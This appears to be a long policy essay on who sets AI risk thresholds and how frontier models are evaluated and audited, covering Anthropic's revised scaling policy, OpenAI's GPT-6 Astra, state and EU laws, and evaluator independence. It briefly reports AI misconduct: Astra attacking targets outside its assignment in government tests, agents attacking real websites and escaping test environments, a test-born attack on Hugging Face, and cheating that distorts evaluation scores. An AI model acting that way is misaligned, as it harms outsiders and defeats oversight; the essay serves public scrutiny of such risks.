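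Anthropic's justification is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of AI development. This argument works only if a pause would increase the risk from competitors by more than it reduces the risk from Anthropic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's models add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add 0.4. If Anthropic paused, some customers would switch to competitors. If that raised the risk from competitors to 0.45 points, the total would fall from 0.5 to 0.45 and the pause would help. If it raised the risk from competitors to 0.6, the pause would make things worse.

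So the argument depends on how much competitors would gain from a pause, which nobody has measured. It also leaves out the possibility that a pause would persuade competitors or governments to act. Another weakness is that every developer can make the same calculation about the others and decide to carry on.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the catastrophic risks, in which case it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one serious competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

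The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. They contain no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke its promise to pause. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that dropping it makes future agreements harder, both between developers and with governments. This seems right even if Anthropic's argument about competitors is correct. A promise to pause is useful to others mainly because it still holds when the developer has strong reasons not to pause, and others now have less reason to believe the next such promise.

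### Who checks Anthropic's decisions?

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. This is a sensible safeguard against the argument's main weakness, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

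An outside organisation reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but it examines procedure, "not substantive outcomes". It could confirm that staff had written and circulated every required report without assessing whether the thresholds in them were sensible. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only when it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request such a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

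Anthropic also decides what "highly capable" means. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company changed the definition in April and again in July, when it settled how to treat AI tools that only prevent a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its earlier pace without these tools, but they restore it to the full pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, but the model wouldn't count as highly capable. According to the July version, this is because the threshold should catch progress that is speeding up dramatically. But the definition also determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises to delay apply, so each change to it affects those protections.

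Anthropic revised another threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, on 26 May 2026. About two weeks later, it announced that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold. The timing doesn't prove that the company changed the threshold to let the model through, and it published a marked-up copy of the revision, so anyone can compare the wording. But outsiders would need the full test results to know whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

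A threshold needs revising if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. Two weeks before Anthropic rewrote the policy, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like. However, the company revising the threshold also has a model to sell, which gives it a conflict of interest.

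Anthropic also grades its own safety goals. For example, it set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company designed a comparison between an automated system and bounties it had run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, ahead of schedule.

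Anthropic then paused, although it no longer had a general duty to do so. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is evidence that a company can stop without a binding promise, but the announcement concerned general release, whereas the old pledge had also covered training.

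### OpenAI decides about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber attacks, High and Critical. According to Jackson and colleagues, a model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. Somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many" and which count as hardened.

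On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The released version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers may use its full cyber abilities.

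OpenAI released Astra two days after labeling it Critical, the most serious level in its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level. But the framework called for a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the release didn't necessarily break the promise. When Stelling and colleagues rated the framework, it described the security measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical ones. OpenAI therefore had to decide both whether Astra was Critical and what protection a Critical model needed.

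Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can reverse the decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

Outsiders could compare OpenAI's announcement with its published definition, and anyone with access could check whether the released model refused advanced cyber requests. UK AISI also tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). That figure became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. But most researchers can't repeat the tests behind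 the Critical label, because OpenAI restricts the full model to a few testers. The restriction is reasonable, but it leaves the public dependent on OpenAI and the evaluators it admits.

The Astra case is better evidence for self-regulation than Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI acted on a suspicion before it had proof, then accepted a label that limited what it could sell. But less cautious managers could have decided, under the same framework, that the systems Astra could break into weren't sufficiently hardened.

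### What governments have fixed

Governments have begun to set numerical thresholds for harm but not for its probability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

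| Rule | Harm it covers | Who decides how likely is too likely |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The developer, in its own thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 100 people or $1 billion in the bill passed in June 2025, which later amendments brought close to California's law | The developer |
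| EU Code of Practice | "Systemic risks", described in words | The developer, which must justify its criteria |
| Seoul commitments | "Severe" risks | The developer, with outside input as appropriate |

The EU Code of Practice gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its requirements go further than California's. A developer that signs the Code must set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, explain them to the EU's AI Office, and include a safety margin. The developer must not go ahead with a model whose risks fail those criteria. Officials can therefore question specific criteria, but the developer still chooses the acceptable level of risk.

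The only indication of probability in California's legal definition is the word "material", so developers can set very different thresholds. Suppose one developer tolerates a one-in-100 chance per year that its model will contribute to an incident covered by the law, and another tolerates one in a million. The first accepts 10,000 times as much risk as the second, yet each could publish a framework and follow it.

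Developers' own definitions of harm also differ from the law. OpenAI's framework reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, and a separate compliance document deals with the legal definitions. Readers therefore have to check which document contains a company's promise before relying on it.

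California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can argue that it complied much more easily than one that promises to keep jailbreak success below 1%.

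At Seoul, governments also set out to identify shared thresholds for severe risk. Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that nobody had yet published an authoritative and generally accepted set.

### Who else could decide?

Developers know their models best. They see results during training, can run tests that nobody else can, and can stop a release within hours. They would have to supply the evidence no matter who set the thresholds. But knowing how likely a model is to cause harm doesn't give a company special authority to decide how much harm other people should tolerate, and the company has a financial interest in setting that level high. Anthropic concedes much of this in its policy, where it proposes that third parties should eventually decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough.

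Regulators answer to elected governments, so they have a better claim than developers do to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. They can also bind every developer in a country. A shared rule would remove much of the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, because a careful company would no longer fall behind domestic competitors by pausing. It could still fall behind foreign ones, which is why Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules.

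The usual objection to regulators, that they are slow and know less than the companies, applies much more to the details of tests than to the level of tolerable harm. Anthropic changed its definition of a highly capable model twice in about four months, and few legislatures could keep up with that. But the number of deaths a society will accept doesn't change each time a developer finds a better way to measure AI research. Regulators can also demand information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which officials draw on industry expertise but have safety claims checked independently. It also advises officials to be ready to replace the measures that determine which developers a rule covers, as well as update the numbers, and this advice would suit risk thresholds too.

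Political disagreement may be a harder problem for regulators than lack of knowledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has tried to limit states' power to regulate AI. If governments can't agree on who may regulate, developers will keep setting the limits by default.

Technical institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI have staff who can test a frontier model and recognise a bad test. They don't sell models, so they have less reason than a developer to conclude that a model is safe. But nobody has given them authority to decide what risk the public should bear, and they depend on developers' cooperation for early access. If an institute could block a release, companies might be less willing to share unfinished models unless the law required them to. Specialists can also misjudge danger, as the biology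 trial showed, and even an accurate estimate of a risk wouldn't settle whether it was worth taking.

Standards bodies bring companies, officials and researchers together to agree on standards that many countries can adopt. A common standard would make developers' claims easier to compare. But consensus takes time, and there may not be enough agreement about frontier AI to write one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing AI standards were mostly written for narrow systems, and that there is no stable scientific consensus about newer ones. Large companies can also afford to send experts to years of meetings, while a patients' group or small charity usually can't. A standards body would therefore be a good place to agree on how to report a test, but not to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

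The people who would bear the risk could also help set the thresholds. A panel of randomly chosen citizens, or one with seats for different groups, could hear evidence and recommend a limit. Its members would have no product to release, and a limit they had helped choose would be harder to dismiss as a deal between companies and officials.

But a panel might struggle to give a usable number. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Those answers can't be converted into a yearly probability. The wording of a question could also affect the result. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, but people may accept one description and reject the other. Organisers could present the same choice in several ways and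 ask members to explain any differences in their answers. They would still have to decide who belongs on the panel, since an epidemic would also kill people in countries not represented on it.

### Splitting the job

No candidate has both the authority and the knowledge to set thresholds, so one proposal is to divide the work. A public body would decide how much harm is tolerable, and a technical body would translate that limit into tests. Aviation works roughly this way, with engineers taking the one-in-a-billion limit and working out what it means for each part of the aircraft.

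To see whether the split would work for AI, suppose a legislature, advised by a citizens' panel, decides that no developer may add more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an AI incident that kills over 50 people. A technical institute then has to write the tests.

It would immediately find that the limit was incomplete. If ten developers each used their full allowance and the risks were independent, the total chance of such an incident would be

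1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰

or about one in 1,000 per year. Perhaps the legislature meant to accept that, or perhaps it wanted one in 10,000 for the whole industry. In the second case, somebody would have to divide the allowance between companies and decide what to leave for newcomers. This is a dispute about fairness and competition, and the institute's expertise wouldn't help to resolve it.

The institute's estimates would also be uncertain. In the earlier ransomware example, a technical body would approve the model if it used the central estimate of the damage, but reject it if it used the highest plausible estimate. So if the legislature set only the limit, the institute would decide how cautious society should be, although it might describe that choice as a technical detail. The public body should therefore also say how sure it wants to be that a model is under the limit.

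A limit might also prove impossible to test. If the institute could never show that the chance of a catastrophe was below one in 10,000, a strict rule would ban every advanced model and a lax one would ban none, and the legislature may have intended neither result. The institute would need to report the problem and ask for a new instruction, such as to require specific safeguards until the evidence improved.

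In the Astra case, the split would have required OpenAI to show an outside body that its restrictions kept the risk under a limit it hadn't chosen. But only 25 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the Critical designation, and SecureBio's four days with the model show how little of such a period an evaluator may get. A technical body would need guaranteed access and enough staff to reach a decision quickly, or its approval would mean little. It would still have had to judge how well Astra could attack real, well-defended targets.

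Despite these problems, dividing the work is better than leaving both jobs to developers. Companies already face difficult choices about caution, fairness and acceptable harm, and they make them privately or avoid stating them. The split would work only if the two bodies could send each other questions, and if the technical body published the assumptions it used to turn the limit into tests. Developers could still set stricter limits for themselves.

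Before they agree on a limit, governments could require each developer to state the yearly probability of a legally defined catastrophe that it is willing to accept, how sure it wants to be that its risk is below that figure, and who approved both numbers. The estimates behind these numbers would be rough, and some developers would probably choose figures that suited their next release. But a legislature could compare the answers, ask why one company tolerates far more risk than another, and use the replies when setting its own limit.

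## Why does the lack of agreed standards matter for regulation and accountability?

A legislature that limits the risk a model may pose also has to specify which tests could show that a model is within the limit. Governments have started to agree on how to run AI tests, but mostly the simpler ones.

### What governments agree on

The main international document is *Best Practice*, guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, and they completed the guidance in July 2026.

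It recommends that evaluators state why they are running a test, define the ability they want to measure and explain why their tasks measure it. When comparing models, they should score all answers the same way, but they may prompt each model differently to see the best it can do. If software grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of the grades. Rules like these could have prevented some of the invalid comparisons between jailbreaks described earlier.

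But the guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capability. It leaves out red teaming of safeguards, assessments by subject experts, uplift studies and tests of agents, although many of its practices would apply to agent tests. It also doesn't discuss how to interpret results. An evaluator could use it to run a multiple-choice biology test, but it would be little help with Holm's account takeover, UK AISI's search for universal jailbreaks or the laboratory trial with 153 novices. A regulator would learn more about real attackers from those three than from the biology test. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

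UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members had agreed on by early 2026, including that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work and report how uncertain the results are. The members had not agreed on whether a test needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also left open how to test a whole system instead of a model, what evaluators should keep secret, and how flexible a report template should be. A regulator needs answers to most of these questions to compare a test result with a risk limit.

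The network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document about benchmarks whose practices are voluntary. NIST released the first draft in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The network was still citing the draft in July. In their comments, the Princeton University researchers urged NIST to treat reliability, which matters when attackers are persistent, as a goal in its own right alongside accuracy.

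In August, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which helps an organisation build an assessment around its own needs. The retailer in the earlier example might find it useful, but a regulator can't easily compare companies that have each designed their own assessment.

The EU has gone further, at least on paper, with a Code of Practice that requires developers' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if the result comes from what the evaluators meant to measure, and external validity if it would hold outside the test. A test is reproducible if other people could repeat it and get similar results.

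Even good evaluators can struggle to meet these requirements. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol had doubtful internal validity because it depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. UK AISI's practice networks have limited external validity because they lack active defenders. Both organisations were open about these problems. The Code sets the right goals, but EU officials still have to judge how much validity is enough.

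### Why an auditor needs criteria

AI auditors can borrow methods for gathering evidence, but they have no agreed description of a good security evaluation. In finance, accounting standards define how a company should report its profits and debts, and auditing standards describe how to check that it did. A financial auditor with only the auditing standards could examine every invoice and still be unable to say whether the reported profit was right, and AI auditors are close to that position.

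Suppose a law requires companies to test their AI agents "adequately" before launch. The retailer relies on Ruiz's open test, which its agent passes. A thief then takes over customers' accounts with the method that Holm's team would have found. The regulator argues that an adequate test would have included specialists. The retailer replies that open competitions are common, that Ruiz ran hers competently, and that no standard required anything else. Each side could find a respected expert to support it.

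A court could still reach a decision without agreed standards. Judges often decide whether a doctor or an engineer took reasonable care without a written rule for the exact case, partly by looking at what others in the profession do. But in AI, much of that practice comes from the companies that the law is supposed to control. Courts also usually rule after someone has been harmed, which would be too late to prevent an epidemic.

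A vague duty is hard on careful companies too. A developer that spends months on testing can't be sure a regulator will accept the work, while a competitor that does much less can claim to have met the same duty.

### What the current rules require

Demand for testing has grown faster than agreement on how to do it. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that nearly 30 countries support an international statement calling for independent evaluations. It also cites a survey in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require tests of advanced models. The table compares four sets of rules.

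| Rule | Who tests or audits | Against what | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, hired by the developer every year | The law's duties, including those on the developer's own safety framework | A report on whether the developer substantially complied |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register, some with a special designation, if a developer chooses to hire one | Methods that designated auditors propose | None that is automatic, though a court may consider the audit |
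| EU AI Act | The developer, and the European Commission if it decides to investigate | General requirements, such as validity | Large fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | No legal penalty |

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest developers. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards can cover how to collect evidence, but they don't define a good jailbreak test. For that, the auditor has to rely largely on the developer's own framework, because the audit covers the law's framework requirements (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor could therefore confirm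 that a company ran every test it had promised, even if the tests were too weak to find anything.

The audits should still be useful. An audit would probably have caught xAI's release of Grok 4 without the documentation xAI had promised in its framework. Auditors will also see more than the public does, because developers must give them unredacted material when they reasonably need it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the audits, like California's fines, give developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

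California has begun by regulating AI auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

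Applicants for this designation must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Two designated organisations could therefore test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions, as Ruiz and Holm did. Every designated organisation must send the state an annual summary of its methods, so good practice may spread. But no developer has to hire one, and a developer isn't liable just because it failed to meet a standard. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive.

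An early version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators were right to remove the presumption, because without agreed tests, a certificate from a lenient auditor could have defeated a valid claim. But removing it also took away a strong reason for developers to volunteer for an audit.

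In a later version, a state commission would have written the standards. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one set would have covered minimum legal compliance and another emerging best practice. The final law has no such commission. However, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) did bring forward the deadline for the state's criteria for choosing organisations, from January 2028 to May 2027.

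The EU has the strongest penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate models itself or through appointed experts, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act is written as if test standards already exist. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. If the Commission fined a company for poor red teaming, the company could reply that nobody has published a standardised protocol for it. It could also cite the international guidance, which the EU helped to write and which omits red teaming. The Commission would have a much easier case against a developer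 that ran no tests or hid a result.

The White House accord is the least specific of the four. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews, Reuters reported in October 2026. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A company that signed it could choose an easy test, pass it and truthfully claim to have kept its word.

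### Proposals to fill the gap

In November 2026, a California state agency published recommendations developed with four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

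This resembles the division of work discussed earlier between a public body and technical specialists. It would correct the main weakness of the Illinois audits, because developers would no longer be measured mostly against their own promises. But somebody would still have to write the standards. The group wants them to refer to existing national and international standards, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Those contain little about red teaming. The recommendations also have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

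The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create national rules for independent audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month.

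The bill's future is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing.

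The lack of test standards affects the dispute over whether states or Congress should regulate AI. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia has the better argument on how to test, since nobody yet knows which methods work best. Schruers has a good point about paperwork, because a developer gains nothing from reporting the same test in several formats. Congress could require one reporting format and still let states demand harder tests.

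### Who pays the evaluator?

Developers usually choose and pay the organisations that evaluate them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted.

Shopping around is easiest when evaluators use different methods. Suppose there are five qualified evaluators, and each independently has a 20% chance of passing a particular model. A developer that can try them in turn and publish only a pass has a

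1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

chance of getting one. Agreed methods would make the verdicts more alike, which would leave less to gain from shopping. A rule that developers must disclose every evaluation they commission would also help. The problem could be harder to detect in AI than in finance, because investors eventually find out whether a bond defaults, while a weakly tested model may go years without causing a disaster.

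Illinois and California both bar paying evaluators based on the result of an evaluation. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a pass, but it can still decline to rehire a strict evaluator. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A METR staff member told a state senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

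Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The California recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies.

Evidence from another industry supports both ideas. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed how factories got their pollution audits. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically above it. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

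But pollution has a legal limit, and a second team can measure emissions from the same chimney. A regulator that assigned AI evaluators at random would remove their reason to please the developer, but without agreed methods it couldn't easily tell a lenient evaluator from one who had honestly used a different test. Pooled funding would therefore work better alongside common standards.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access, whoever pays them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, provided free by OpenAI, to investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A small nonprofit might not have been able to afford the work otherwise, but it's awkward for an investigator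 to need a large gift from the company under investigation.

The supply of independent specialists is also small. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement California's AI law, reports that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, but a strict ban on past or future ties to developers could leave very few qualified auditors.

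### Who controls the report?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish and still wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors.

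Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with have control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

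The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but Reuters also heard that the information a company wants to protect can be what readers need to judge a model's risk. OpenAI's stated practice is a good minimum, since readers who know about a major redaction can be cautious. Anthropic's approval right is harder to defend because new evaluators have the least bargaining power, and a published report may not show what the company refused to approve. If evaluators gave regulators unredacted reports, as the California recommendations propose, someone without a commercial interest could check whether a redaction had concealed a danger.

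The Hugging Face investigation illustrates how much can depend on these arrangements. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions about the report.

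They deserve credit for disclosing this, because readers of most reports would never know. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for minimum conditions, including evaluators' control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The signatories also want several evaluators to get the same access as a developer's own safety staff, which would make it harder for a company to depend on one friendly reviewer.

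Readers also need to know how thorough an evaluation was. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A level would let a reader distinguish a week of interviews from a year of close inspection, both of which a company could describe as an independent evaluation under the White House accord. It doesn't show how safe a model is.

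### The case against fixing tests early

Critics of early standards have a good argument about speed. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated, then in the 18 months between July 2026 and the first Illinois audits it would grow by a factor of

2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14

A test that was hard when the law firms wrote their summaries could be trivial by the time an auditor used it. Attack methods also change, so a required list of jailbreaks would soon consist of ones developers had already blocked.

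Developers may also train their models on a fixed test, which is the concern with the GPT-Red tests of Astra. Secret questions reduce this problem, and NIST has launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. But PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version includes few datasets and tasks. The questions may not stay secret either, since a developer that runs a model on its own computers could record them.

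Legal requirements can also turn testing into a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and his colleagues found that organisations tend to do the minimum when they test only to comply with a law. He says this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead about companies that volunteer for tests mainly to reassure the public, which she thinks strong legal requirements would prevent. Both are probably right, since a company that doesn't want to find problems can run a superficial test with or without a law.

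*Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It favours laws that first make companies disclose evidence, so that later rules can draw on it. But evidence from incompatible tests is hard to compare. If ten developers publish success rates based on different goals, judges and numbers of tries, a legislator who reads all ten may learn very little about which safeguards work.

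### Standardising the process first

A common reply to the critics is to standardise how evaluators work and report before standardising what they test. A regulator could require every report to state who paid for the evaluation and include the details recommended earlier for findings and scores, such as the testers' access and the judge's error rate. These requirements would still apply when new jailbreaks appear, and developers couldn't meet them by training a model to pass a test. SecureBio's disclosure of how little time it had with Astra shows how informative such details can be.

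Parts of this approach already have support. The international network agrees on transparency and on reporting uncertainty, and OpenAI has said that evaluators should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Illinois requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a format that software can read, which will make them easier to compare.

Tests also need a common containment standard. In 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, and the Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The international guidance doesn't explain how to configure the isolated environments in which agents run. One bill in Congress would exclude incidents during tests from its reporting rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch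 Bill* (2026), although the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The usual objections to early standards are weak here. Rules on isolating agents, monitoring them and reporting escapes would need updates, but they wouldn't reveal test questions, and they would better protect outsiders who never agreed to take part.

A process standard can't ensure that a test is good. Two beginners could spend an afternoon attacking a model, document everything perfectly and find nothing. An expert would see from the report that the test was weak, but a regulator would also need the power to reject it. The regulator could require a minimum number of hours of skilled work, but a company could spend those hours on easy attacks.

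Repeat tests would be harder to evade. As in Gujarat, a regulator could pick some evaluations at random and pay a second team to test the same model, with the same access but its own choice of attacks. If the second team quickly found serious flaws that the first had missed, the regulator would have concrete evidence that the first test was inadequate. Developers couldn't prepare for a fixed list of attacks because the regulator wouldn't prescribe one, and evaluators would know that someone might check their work.

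Repeat tests would cost money and use the time of scarce specialists, so a regulator could run them on only a few models. Some comparisons would also be unfair, because a second team can miss flaws or get lucky, and it may know about attacks discovered after the first team's test. A regulator should therefore not punish an evaluator for one missed flaw. But after some years of repeat tests, it would have a record of which methods regularly miss serious problems, which it could use to write the first rules on what a test must include.
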